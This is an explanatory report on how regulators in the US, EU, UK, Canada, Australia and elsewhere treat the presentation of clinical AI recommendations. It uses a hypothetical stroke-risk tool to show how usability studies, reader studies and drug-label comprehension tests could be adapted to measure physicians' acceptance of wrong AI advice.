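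The forum says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, so even a final version would not require a manufacturer to run any of these studies.

### When, where and in what order

The US, Canadian and British regulators have published the most detailed joint advice on how to show information to users. The version from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). It covers who needs information and why, what to include, where and when it should appear, and how to design it.

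Several of their suggestions concern the choices that a designer of the stroke tool would have to make:

- **Timing.** On-screen warnings can appear at a high-risk step or when the input or output has certain features. The tool could ask about past bleeding at the moment it recommends an anticoagulant.
- **Order.** Makers can arrange content by importance, or in whatever way best helps users process it and make informed decisions.
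- **Stated confidence.** Makers can communicate confidence intervals for outputs, so "5%" might become "5%, plausible range 3% to 8%".
- **Placement.** The interface can respond to the user through text, alerts, diagrams or sound, so important facts need not be in a manual.

This advice covers more of what appears on the screen than US labeling law does. It could also have helped the dermatologist in Gerke's melanoma case, since the agencies suggest telling users which patient groups the training data underrepresented and allow for a warning triggered by the input. A well-timed question about bleeding might help the woman with the unrecorded hemorrhage, even though her record contained nothing to trigger a warning.

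The agencies do not address whether software should give an instruction or a number, or whether it should state the chance of a stroke or the chance of avoiding one. They recommend a design process that involves users and includes validation, but set no test or passing result. MHRA and its partners call the principles "considerations", so ignoring them does not by itself break a rule.

### The United Kingdom

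The MHRA's long-standing guidance on stand-alone software usually treats decision support as a medical device if it applies automated reasoning, even just a calculation. All four stroke displays would probably qualify, since an algorithm produces the estimate behind each. As in the EU, a good explanation does not exempt the software from device law.

Great Britain's device rules derive from the EU directives that preceded the MDR, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR itself. The British rules require makers to provide instructions for use and to reduce the risk of use error caused by a device's ergonomics. As with the MDR, it is unclear whether these requirements cover a physician who correctly follows a wrong instruction. The rules have also traditionally put much decision support in the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products, so there may be no outside reviewer to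 raise the question.

The British government is considering a new framework. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an expert advisory body without statutory powers, described in its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. The commission's call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a representative sample, and the question concerned the whole framework, so the result is weak evidence about support for rules on presentation.

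The National Commission published its final report on September 10, 2026, the same day that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, published *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The report recommended a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the first stage to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must put on their cars.

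Staged authorization would suit a product whose advice could become more directive over time. The stroke tool might start in a few hospitals, showing only the percentage. MHRA could then allow those hospitals to trial the instruction, and permit a wider release only if their physicians rejected most of the tool's wrong recommendations. This would avoid the problem with the forum's earlier idea, because the evidence would come from the display the maker wanted to sell. Staged authorization would work only if hospitals tracked physicians' responses as well as the model's accuracy.

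Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, told Healthcare Management that patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians". A maker could claim to meet that standard by printing "for decision support only" under every instruction. If physicians still followed 95% of the wrong instructions, the software would in practice replace their judgment. The commission's recommendations are advice to the government and do not themselves change the law.

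### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both free some decision support software from full device regulation, on terms similar to those of the Cures Act. Health Canada's 2019 software guidance excludes a product that meets four criteria. The product must not process medical images or signals, and it must display, analyze or print medical information. It must only support decisions by a professional, patient or caregiver, and its maker must not intend it to replace a professional's clinical judgment about an individual patient.

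Unlike the American exclusion, Canada's can include software for patients. Its fourth criterion is about whether the software replaces judgment, whereas the American criterion is about whether the basis of a recommendation can be reviewed. A company whose software ranks options without explaining them could therefore argue that it meets the Canadian criteria because the physician still chooses.

Display A is harder to classify. Its maker would argue that the software doesn't replace anyone's judgment, because a physician has to sign the prescription. Health Canada could reply that "start an anticoagulant" is itself a treatment decision about an individual patient. The criterion depends on the maker's intention, so neither side would need to measure how often physicians disagree with the software.

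If the software is a device, Canada's labeling regulation requires the mandatory information to be legible, permanent, prominent and easy for the intended user to understand. Like section 502(c) of the US act, the regulation governs required information, not the wording of a recommendation. In 2025 Health Canada added guidance for machine learning devices in its three higher risk classes, and this guidance covers both information for users and evidence of performance.

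In 2021 Australia exempted decision support software from inclusion in its register of therapeutic goods if it meets three conditions. The software must serve only to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional, it must not directly process images or signals from another device, and its maker must not intend it to replace the professional's judgment. Display D makes no recommendation, but it probably qualifies because a risk figure can support one.

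Australia's exemption has a narrower effect than the US and Canadian exclusions because exempt software remains a medical device. Its maker avoids registration but must still meet the national principles for safety and performance. If physicians using display A began giving anticoagulants to patients who then bled, the Australian regulator would already have authority over the product. FDA would have to make a formal finding before it could regulate a list that Congress had excluded. But the Australian regulator might learn of the problem only after patients had been hurt.

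Neither country's conditions require more than one option. A developer with one sound recommendation therefore has no reason to list inferior drugs alongside it, as critics said FDA's 2022 guidance encouraged American developers to do. But "replace" is vague, so a developer can't tell how strongly it may word a recommendation.

### How far regulators follow the forum

Japan, South Korea and China belong to the forum and have their own device laws. IMDRF (2026) asked members in September how far they had implemented its documents. The table gives their answers for the 2014 risk framework and the two documents from 2025.

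| Member | 2014 risk framework | 2025 software characterization | 2025 machine learning principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partly | Fully | Fully |
| European Union | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| United Kingdom | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Canada | Partly | Fully | Fully |
| Australia | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Japan | Partly | Fully | Fully |
| South Korea | Partly | Fully | Fully |
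| China | Fully | Partly | Fully |

China reports that it follows a framework in which a more directive output can raise the risk category, while Japan and South Korea report following it in part. All three also report that they fully apply the principles on machine learning, including the one on the human-AI team.

These answers are weak evidence of what a maker must do, because members assess themselves and "fully" means only that they follow all the relevant elements, concepts and principles. The United States reports that it fully applies the machine learning principles, yet a developer can sell the stroke model's ranked list there without showing FDA any study of physicians. Both are possible because the principles cover medical devices and the list is not one. A country can therefore adopt principle 7 and still leave widely used decision support untested.

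### The four displays compared

The table is based on the same assumptions as the earlier US comparison, which are that the software uses written records and ordinary laboratory results, its users are physicians, and its output is well explained. "Form" covers only the recommendation itself. Showing that physicians can operate the software is not enough to count as a test of effect.

The rules in the table mostly regulate the form of a recommendation indirectly. A maker that chooses an instruction may face a different legal status or a stricter review, but no jurisdiction in the table clearly forbids instructions. None clearly requires a maker to compare an instruction with a flag, or the wording "a 5% chance of a stroke" with "a 95% chance of no stroke".

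| Jurisdiction | Device status of displays A to D | Duty to disclose | Duty on form | Duty to test effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | **A:** device, but FDA does not enforce if it is the only appropriate option. **B:** not a device. **C and D:** probably devices under enforcement discretion | **B:** must enable review of its basis to stay outside device law. **A, C and D:** the same condition for enforcement discretion, otherwise device labeling | Indirect: a list and an instruction can have different legal status | **B:** none. **A, C and D:** none under enforcement discretion; for regulated devices, FDA may want usability evidence, but a test of effect is uncertain |
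| European Union | **A to D:** devices; **A** may be in a higher class than **B** | Yes, under the MDR; more from August 2028 under the AI Act, unless the EU changes it | General duty to reduce use error; no rule on instructions or numbers | Uncertain; the AI Act's duty on human oversight could support one from August 2028 |
| Great Britain | **A to D:** probably devices | Yes, in the instructions for use | General duty to reduce use error | Uncertain; no explicit duty |
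| Canada | **A:** uncertain. **B, C and D:** probably excluded | Yes, if a device; none under device law if excluded | Prominence and clarity of required labeling only | None if excluded; uncertain if a device |
| Australia | **A:** device, exemption uncertain. **B, C and D:** devices, probably exempt from registration | Yes, even if exempt | Uncertain | Uncertain; general duty to be safe and perform as intended |
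| Japan, South Korea and China | **A to D:** uncertain | Probably, if a device | Uncertain | Uncertain; all three report applying the principle on the human-AI team |

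## What do current usability and reader studies test, and what do they miss?

Device makers already run two kinds of study in which clinicians use the product. Human factors validation tests whether any part of the screen, controls or instructions leads users into dangerous mistakes. A reader study measures whether clinicians judge cases more accurately with the AI than without it. Neither normally compares one display with another, and both can miss a display that makes clinicians accept bad advice too often.

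### How human factors validation works

The main international standard for usability work on medical devices is IEC 62366-1. Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) describes it as a general blueprint that regulators outside the United States widely accept. FDA recognizes a version of the standard but has its own guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which it reissued in August 2026 after announcing plans for only minor updates.

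Under the 2016 guidance, the maker first lists everything users must do with the device and picks out the critical tasks. A task is critical if doing it wrong or failing to do it could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. FDA has makers choose these tasks by the severity of the possible harm because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. If a version of the stroke model analyzed ECG tracings, it would be a device, and its critical tasks might include reading the risk figure correctly and noticing a warning about bleeding.

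The maker improves the design through early tests and then validates the finished product with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants should get the same training as real customers, with a gap before the test because people forget what they learn. Testers watch them work through realistic scenarios and record errors and "close calls", where someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. They then interview participants about what went wrong.

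Usability testing works well for finding confusing displays, as one of FDA's hypothetical examples shows. Three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen, repeats the test and finds no further errors on that task. The same method could identify a stroke display that leads some physicians to read 5% as 50%.

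### What 15 users can detect

If one user in ten makes a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 users makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. The chance falls to 54% for an error that one user in 20 makes, and to 14% for one in 100. FDA supports its minimum of 15 users with a 2003 experiment by Faulkner on 60 software users, in which samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never fewer than 90%. The agency warns that estimates of this kind rest on unrealistic assumptions and calls 15 a practical minimum.

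Testers can find a problem when only one or two people run into it, but they need many more participants to measure how often it happens. Suppose 15 physicians see an instruction to prescribe an anticoagulant to a patient who shouldn't have one, and 6 prescribe it. That is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68%. If another 15 physicians saw a flag instead, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 35 percentage points. The test could easily miss a display that raised acceptance of bad advice by 15 points, which would mean 150 more inappropriate prescriptions for every 1,000 patients who got bad advice.

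FDA doesn't intend validation to answer that question. According to the guidance, the purpose is to find the cause of an error and fix the design, not to measure how often the error occurs or apply a numerical pass mark. When a maker changes a marketed device to correct a problem, FDA suggests showing participants the old and new versions together and asking which design they think is better. But physicians could easily prefer a design that gives an instruction because it saves time.

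### Is following wrong advice a use error?

The FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The error must not stem solely from a device failure, and it must be one that caused or could cause harm.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's brain hemorrhage appears in a scanned letter that the software can't read but her physician can. The screen displays "Start an anticoagulant", and the physician prescribes one without opening the letter. The physician does not expect the bleeding that follows, which may kill the patient. The software's advice was wrong, but the physician could have caught the mistake, so the device was not solely responsible. Prescribing without opening the letter was then a use error if the manufacturer expected physicians to check the file, but correct use if it expected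 them to follow the recommendation on the screen.

Makers of decision support have good reason to state that physicians must use their own judgment, since the American, Canadian and Australian exclusions all depend on something like that. A maker that says this can hardly argue that it expected physicians to obey. Following wrong advice is therefore better read as a use error when the physician had the information needed to reject it. The term fits less well if nobody could have known about the hemorrhage, and the maker should then treat the missing history as a separate hazard.

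FDA's guidance includes a table of sample test results in which a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. FDA counts this as a task failure and suggests reducing false alarms, as well as changing the manual and the training. By the same reasoning, believing a device when it is wrong should also count as a task failure.

If accepting wrong advice were treated as a use error, deciding whether to act on the stroke recommendation would become a critical task, and the maker would have to include it in the validation test. To test this properly, the maker would have to show physicians some wrong recommendations and define a successful response in advance.

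If physicians accepted the bad advice, the maker would have to find out why and try to fix the problem by changing the design. FDA does not accept a promise to add a warning or more training without data showing that the change works. It tolerates remaining serious errors only if the maker shows that reducing them further is impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. A reviewer could then reasonably ask why the maker chose an instruction instead of a flag or a percentage.

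Even so, the method would not give the reviewer a benchmark rate to compare results against. If one of 15 physicians accepted the bad advice in one maker's test and nine of 15 did in another's, neither result would automatically pass or fail. A display that made physicians suspicious of all advice could also do well on the test, unless the maker counted rejections of good advice as errors too.

### The usability appendix in FDA's 2025 draft

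FDA addresses usability more directly in an appendix to its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. The appendix covers devices that don't need a human factors validation report, generally because they have no critical tasks. In it, FDA explains that users may be unable to verify a complex model's recommendations, and that model outputs are harder to interpret when a decision is urgent or users have little training in reading them.

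FDA therefore wants to know whether users can consistently and correctly "receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device. Testing whether users can apply the information brings the test closer to clinical decisions. For more complex products, FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they did next. The appendix is also broader than the 2016 guidance because makers may have to address any potential harm from misinterpretation, not only serious harm.

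Elsewhere in the draft, FDA warns that poorly designed explanations could "significantly mislead users", so makers should test their explanations. FDA adds that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control that risk. For example, a maker could not safely assume that a line about missing bleeding histories would stop physicians from following an instruction.

FDA's draft leaves much of the study design to the maker. A company that chooses to use a usability study as evidence that it has controlled a risk should set the protocol and analysis plan in advance and justify its method. FDA does not specifically ask the company to include wrong outputs or a second display in the study. A study might find that physicians acted on 95% of the recommendations, which would be excellent if all of them were correct but alarming if a fifth were wrong.

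### When FDA sees the results

A maker may run a usability test without sending FDA the results. New guidance, which FDA published on May 29, 2026 and began applying on August 1, helps makers decide what to submit. FDA staff explained its three categories at a July town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026):

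- **Category 1:** a conclusion and a short summary, for changes that do not affect how people use the device.
- **Category 2:** a written explanation of why the maker is not submitting validation data.
- **Category 3:** a full report with the results of validation testing.

Replacing an infusion pump's monochrome programming screen with a color touchscreen belongs in category 3. Improving the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions, without changing the interface, belongs in category 1.

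The lesion example makes sense for buttons and menus, which work the same way whatever the algorithm does, but less sense for reliance, because an algorithm update can change how the same screen affects physicians' decisions. Physicians who have learned to double-check an unreliable detector may stop checking once it improves, and then miss more of its remaining errors. A better algorithm can also change which display leads to the best decisions, as the earlier comparison of instructions and flags showed.

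Changing the stroke display from a percentage to an instruction alters the interface, so it would not fit category 1, but the maker might still avoid submitting a test. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, explains that FDA added a final step to the decision process, in which makers consider the interface's history of use, its complexity and whether existing safeguards are adequate. The guidance associates complexity with programming, monitoring, maintenance and long sequences of steps. The instruction "Start an anticoagulant" involves none of these, so the maker could argue for category 2.

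FDA could disagree, because its staff said makers may also need to weigh other factors, including the clinical impact of use. Lenz reports that reviewers generally expect human factors results and advises companies to have them ready. Makers must still do the usability work that FDA's quality rules require, and the categories determine only how much of it reviewers receive with the application.

### What a reader study measures

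In a typical reader study, radiologists interpret a set of scans with and without the AI, and researchers compare their answers with the best available diagnosis. When the same radiologists read the same scans both ways, differences in skill or case difficulty are less likely to distort the AI's measured effect. FDA's 2025 draft lists reader studies among several ways to validate an AI device, alongside diagnostic accuracy studies and clinical outcome trials.

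A reader study can show how an AI affects radiologists' accuracy, which a test of the model alone cannot. An AI that finds only the tumors radiologists would have found anyway doesn't improve their accuracy, however well it scores by itself, and one that marks too many harmless spots may reduce it.

A rise in average accuracy can hide a serious drop on the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose radiologists read 100 scans, and the AI is right on 90 and wrong on 10. Without AI, the radiologists get 80% of each group right. With AI, they get 95% of the first group right but only 40% of the second. Their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, even though they now get four of the last ten scans right instead of eight. Researchers can report the two groups separately, but ten scans would give only a rough estimate of accuracy when the AI is wrong.

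The 9.5-point gain is the combined effect of the model and its display, and researchers can't tell how much came from each. To find out how another display would have changed the result, they would need another arm in which radiologists saw the same AI answers in a different form.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* shows that comparing ways of presenting AI output in a simulated-use study is practical. Researchers built a viewer for assessing lung nodules on heart CT scans. They created two versions of the AI's output, one with an explanation and one without, and two introductory tutorials. Radiologists always assessed each case before they saw the AI's recommendation, so the study did not vary when the recommendation appeared.

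FDA doesn't require even an ordinary reader study for many imaging tools. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these products, 59% were triage tools, which flag suspicious scans so that clinicians read them sooner. The core study that FDA requires for triage tools measures the AI's performance without clinicians.

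That study can't show whether physicians treat the absence of a flag as reassurance. FDA has been concerned about this kind of misunderstanding. McNamara and colleagues describe a letter in which the agency reminded health care providers that triage software for large blocked arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

FDA's rules require makers of software that marks possible lesions to describe their prespecified performance testing in detail, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. Fixing the test in advance stops a maker from picking the most flattering analysis afterward, but the maker can still choose to test just one display.

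Some products in McNamara and colleagues' review gave a yes-or-no answer, others a category such as "high" suspicion, and others a numerical score. Scores were about three times as common as categories. The researchers warn that seemingly minor differences in output could dramatically change clinical results. But separate studies of different products can't establish which format works best, because the models differ too.

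### A large trial of one presentation

Even a very large randomized trial has this limitation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on some images.

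Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

The trial provides much stronger evidence than a reader study because the radiologists were screening real patients in an ordinary program. A health service that adopts the same software and procedure doesn't need to know how much of the benefit came from the display, but this becomes important if someone changes the display. If the developer replaced the score with "Recall this woman", the algorithm would be the same, but the trial would not show whether radiologists recalled more healthy women as a result.

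The same kind of display was used for every woman in the AI group, so more participants would not have solved this problem. The researchers could have randomly split that group, about 53,000 women, between two displays. This would have given them evidence about both the AI program as a whole and the difference between the displays, though a small difference in missed cancers might still have been hard to detect.

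### What the public can see

Hospitals and patients usually have to rely on the summaries that FDA publishes when it authorizes a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a September 2025 review, covered 691 devices cleared through 2023. The summaries gave no study design for about 47% of them, and only six devices had a randomized trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an August 2026 census, states its result in its title and covers devices that FDA authorized through December 5, 2025.

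These figures concern clinical evidence in general, so they don't show how many makers tested usability. Some makers may have given FDA a thorough report that isn't in the public summary. It would be more relevant to count the summaries that state how many clinicians used the device in a test, what errors they made and how often they accepted a wrong output.

The example of a good summary in FDA's 2025 draft contains none of those numbers. It describes fictional software that screens ECGs for "Disease X", and includes the model's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, along with the age, sex and race of the patients in the training data. Its only sentence on human factors states that the manufacturer did the testing and provided the documentation.

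Yet the wording of this product's output could matter a great deal. A positive result begins with "Presence of Disease X," followed by advice to confirm the diagnosis with further evaluation. According to the summary's figures, 44 of every 100 patients who get that message don't have the disease. The older product in the comparison reports only a "possibility" of disease, and the summary describes the two outputs as similar. A hospital could learn from the summary how accurate the algorithm is, but not whether physicians who read "presence" order the follow-up test or start treatment without it.

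## What presentation test could a regulator require before deployment?

A regulator could require the maker of a clinical AI tool to show clinicians the same outputs, some of them wrong, in different displays and count how often clinicians act on each. No device regulator clearly asks for this today, but medicines regulators have tested written information on its intended users for about twenty years, and their methods and pass marks are a useful starting point.

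### What medicines regulators already test

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug without a prescription may have to show that ordinary shoppers understand its label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) sets out the method. The company picks the messages that could do the most harm if misunderstood, and sets a target for each before the study begins. Participants read the label and answer questions about invented people, such as whether a pregnant woman called Sally may take Drug X. Interviewers also ask participants to explain their answers, since someone guessing between "okay" and "not okay" would be right half the time.

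A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. If the target is 85% and 264 of 300 people answer correctly, the score is 88%, but the interval starts at about 84%, so the message fails. FDA also wants studies to include enough participants with limited literacy that researchers can examine that group's results separately.

FDA once ran such a study itself. Makers of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, had told the agency that the need for consumer studies was a barrier to selling it without a prescription. FDA therefore wrote a model label and paid contractors to test it on 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. In FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, the targets were 80%, 85% or 90%, depending on how much a mistake would matter, and six of the eight main measures met them. "Call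 911 immediately" missed its 90% target because, although 90.3% of participants understood it, the lower bound of the confidence interval was 87.9%.

FDA accepted the label anyway because the result was close, the scoring had been strict, and further analysis suggested that people understood the message better than the score indicated. It still recommended that companies try to improve the wording. FDA could still use its judgment despite the pass mark, but anyone can see which message missed the target and why FDA accepted it.

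The European Union requires drug companies to consult patients to make sure that the leaflet in a medicine's box is "legible, clear and easy to use". The law doesn't prescribe a method, but the Kosovo Medicines Agency's *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025), which follows the EU rules, describes one. An interviewer asks each participant 12 to 15 questions. Participants have to find the information in the leaflet, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. The company revises the leaflet until ten people do well with it, then tests it on ten more.

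At least 90% of participants should find each piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, the pass mark is 16 out of 20. Each question must meet this mark separately, so good answers about storage can't make up for bad ones about overdose. Testing 20 people is enough to improve a leaflet but only roughly measures how well people understand it. If only 70% of patients would understand a warning, there is still a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 participants will.

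Even so, the test can expose a poor design. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that applied the 16-out-of-20 mark to the European Commission's own model leaflet. That leaflet passed on 3 of 15 key points, while an alternative based on information-design principles passed on 8.

For television and radio advertisements, FDA wrote rules about form instead. Congress had required drug companies in 2007 to state the main risks in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) contains five standards for doing so:

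- The language must be easy for consumers to understand.
- The audio must be at least as understandable as the rest of the advertisement.
- On television, the risks must appear as text while the viewer hears them.
- That text must be easy to read.
- No sounds or images may be likely to interfere with understanding.

These standards don't require a company to show that any particular share of viewers understood the risks. In its own experiment, FDA found that people understood risks better when they saw and heard them at the same time, but it found no evidence that cheerful images reduced understanding. The agency still kept the standard on interfering sounds and images, citing other research.

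"Neutral" was harder to define. FDA knew of no earlier federal definition it could use. It first proposed to read the word as "unbiased", but finally decided not to treat it separately from "clear" and "conspicuous". Companies had to comply from November 2024, 17 years after Congress acted.

People can understand a label without acting on it correctly. FDA states that comprehension studies "do not predict consumer behavior" and relies on actual-use studies to predict it. According to *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, comprehension is often above 90%, but people may be worse at choosing or using a drug correctly because that can require combining several facts. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues review, 1,397 adults understood one-page leaflets better than a four-page one but made no better decisions with them. A test of clinical AI should therefore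 measure decisions from the start.

### Fixing the outputs, including wrong ones

To test the stroke model, the maker would first run it on a set of patient records and save the results. Every display would then use the same estimates and cut-off. Otherwise, a difference between displays could come from the model, as it may have done when GPT-4 gave different diagnoses in different formats. Adam and colleagues kept the advice constant in this way when they compared instructions with flags. Software that rewords its advice each time is harder to hold constant, and RAPS quotes FDA as acknowledging that methods developed for fixed outputs may not be appropriate for it.

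Before any clinician takes part, a panel of specialists decides which patients should get an anticoagulant. The panel needs the full record, including documents that the model can't read. If its members disagree about a patient, the testers should drop the case or count either answer as correct.

Some of the saved outputs must be wrong, preferably real mistakes the model has made. An absurd recommendation is easy to reject, so it reveals little about over-reliance. The 74-year-old woman is a good case because the model recommends an anticoagulant, but the scanned letter about her brain hemorrhage gives a careful physician a reason to refuse. The set should also include errors of omission, such as the case of a man whose estimate falls below the cut-off only because his record leaves out an earlier stroke.

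Raising the share of wrong outputs shortens the test but can make physicians suspicious of the model. If the model is wrong for one patient in ten, a realistic set would need 100 cases to include ten errors, which would take more than three hours at two minutes a case. If half the outputs were wrong, physicians would soon learn to distrust all of them. A set of 40 cases with ten errors would take about 80 minutes and match the share of wrong recommendations that Mastrianni and colleagues used. Testers can later weight the results to match the model's real error rate, but weighting can't correct for any suspicion that the extra errors created.

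### Randomizing clinicians to displays

The testers then randomly assign each physician to one display, balancing the groups by specialty and experience. Showing both displays to every physician would require fewer participants, but a physician who had just seen a series of percentages might read the next instruction differently.

Everything else should match the product as physicians would use it, including the patient's chart and any pre-filled order. Physicians must be able to open the scanned letter. If the test hides it, the regulator can't tell from their acceptance of the bad advice whether the display discouraged them from checking.

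The test also needs a fixed display to compare the maker's display with. The comparison display doesn't have to be neutral, and critics can fairly object that no display is. Reporting a 5% chance of a stroke draws attention to the danger, reporting a 95% chance of no stroke is reassuring, and a blank screen may lead a physician to overlook the question. FDA's trouble with the word "neutral" suggests that a better definition won't solve this problem.

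FDA already recommends a similar test for nonprescription drugs, where a company that departs from the standard label format should test its version against the standard one. For stroke-risk tools, a regulator could publish a plain reference display, such as "Of 100 patients like this one, 5 will have a stroke within a year and 95 will not." The regulator would still have to defend its choice of reference, but makers could outperform that display with a better design.

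Another group of physicians should work without AI. If 12% of them prescribe the drug to patients who shouldn't get it, and 30% of those using the maker's display do, the tool has raised the error rate by 18 percentage points.

### Measuring the framing effect

Four measurements cover most of what a regulator needs:

- **Acceptance of right advice:** how often physicians take the action that a correct output supports.
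- **Acceptance of wrong advice:** how often they take the action that an incorrect output supports.
- **Final accuracy:** how often their decision matches the panel's, after weighting for the model's real error rate.
- **Time:** how long they take from opening the case to deciding.

Because a percentage isn't a recommendation, the testers have to define acceptance by what the physician does. For the stroke model, acceptance could mean prescribing an anticoagulant when the estimate is above the 2% cut-off, whichever display the physician sees.

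The framing effect is then the difference between two probabilities for the same output:

P(physician acts | display 1) − P(physician acts | display 2)

If 30% of physicians act on wrong outputs when they are shown as instructions and 20% do when they are shown as percentages, the framing effect for wrong outputs is 10 percentage points. The testers need a separate figure for right outputs, since it is good if more physicians act on those.

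A difference in how clinicians respond to two displays is a framing effect in the strict sense only when both displays state the same facts. An instruction adds a judgment that a percentage doesn't contain, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of the judgment and the wording. That is enough to decide which display is safer, but a designer who wants to know whether to replace "start" with "consider" would have to change only that word.

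Time matters because a display that improves accuracy by making physicians read for three minutes may be useless in a busy clinic. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, neither AI display slowed decisions.

Asking physicians which display they prefer is a poor substitute for these measurements. Yang and colleagues describe a US survey in which 87% of people who had received a medication guide rated their understanding of it as average or better. In a separate study that tested patients on such guides, the average comprehension score was 53%.

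### How many clinicians the test needs

Suppose the true rates of accepting wrong advice are 30% with one display and 20% with the other. A test at the usual 5% significance level should have at least an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The standard formula for comparing two proportions uses 1.96 for the significance level, 0.84 for the power, and the average of the two rates, 0.25:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

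Each group therefore needs about 293 judgments on wrong outputs if the judgments are independent. But some physicians are more trusting than others, so answers from the same physician are correlated, and ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. With ten wrong outputs per physician and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 557 judgments, or 56 physicians, per group.

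The table shows how the number changes with the assumptions.

| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong outputs per physician | Correlation | Physicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% against 20% | 10 | 0.1 | 56 |
| 30% against 20% | 20 | 0.1 | 43 |
| 30% against 20% | 10 | 0.3 | 109 |
| 25% against 20% | 10 | 0.1 | 208 |

Doubling the number of wrong outputs reduces the required group size by only 13 physicians and makes the session much longer. Halving the difference that the test must detect nearly quadruples the required group size. A regulator would therefore have to decide how large an increase in bad decisions the test should detect before it could set the study's size.

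Comparing two displays would require 112 physicians under the first set of assumptions. That is far more than the minimum of 15 users per group that FDA recommends for human factors validation, but well below the 438 clinicians Adam and colleagues recruited for their crisis-line experiment. Adding a group without AI would bring the total to 168.

The formula leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which errors are chosen. If every physician sees the same ten errors, the result may depend on those ten patients. Drawing each physician's errors at random from a pool of 60 would make the result more representative, but the pool would take longer to prepare.

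### Setting a pass mark

A regulator could follow FDA's approach to drug labels, which requires the confidence interval to clear a target and so makes it harder for a company with a small sample to pass. A rule that passed any display not significantly worse than the reference would reward bad studies, because a test with eight physicians would almost never find a significant difference.

For the stroke tool, the regulator could require the upper end of the interval for extra acceptance of wrong advice to be below 10 percentage points. Suppose physicians accept 20% of wrong outputs with both displays, each physician sees ten wrong outputs, and the correlation among each physician's responses is 0.1. The maker would then need about 48 physicians per group for an 80% chance of passing. With a 5-point limit, it would need about 191 per group.

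The pass mark also has to cover correct advice, so that a display can't pass just by making physicians ignore the tool. The regulator could set a second limit on how much physicians' acceptance of correct advice may fall, or require their final decisions to be more accurate than they are without AI.

Some cases should have their own limits. Yang and colleagues describe a label study for a nonprescription contraceptive in which 163 participants scored at least 95% on 10 of 11 main points, but only 89% understood the warning about an earlier blood clot. The reviewers recommend that regulators name the messages that must pass, so that a good average isn't enough when there is a dangerous failure. For an anticoagulant tool, a patient with a recent brain hemorrhage is an obvious case to give its own limit. If 20% of physicians accepted the bad advice on one such case, the margin of error with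 56 physicians per group would be about 10 percentage points, so the regulator might want to include several such patients.

### Why a flat ban on instructions can fail

The earlier comparison of instructions and flags showed that the better display depends on the model's accuracy. Banning instructions could therefore rule out the better display for some models, even if wrong instructions are more persuasive than wrong percentages.

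Here is how to find the break-even point, using invented numbers. Compared with a percentage, an instruction raises physicians' final accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 30 points when the model is wrong. If *q* is the share of cases in which the model is right, the instruction helps overall when:

5*q* > 30(1 − *q*), so *q* > 30 ÷ 35 ≈ 86%

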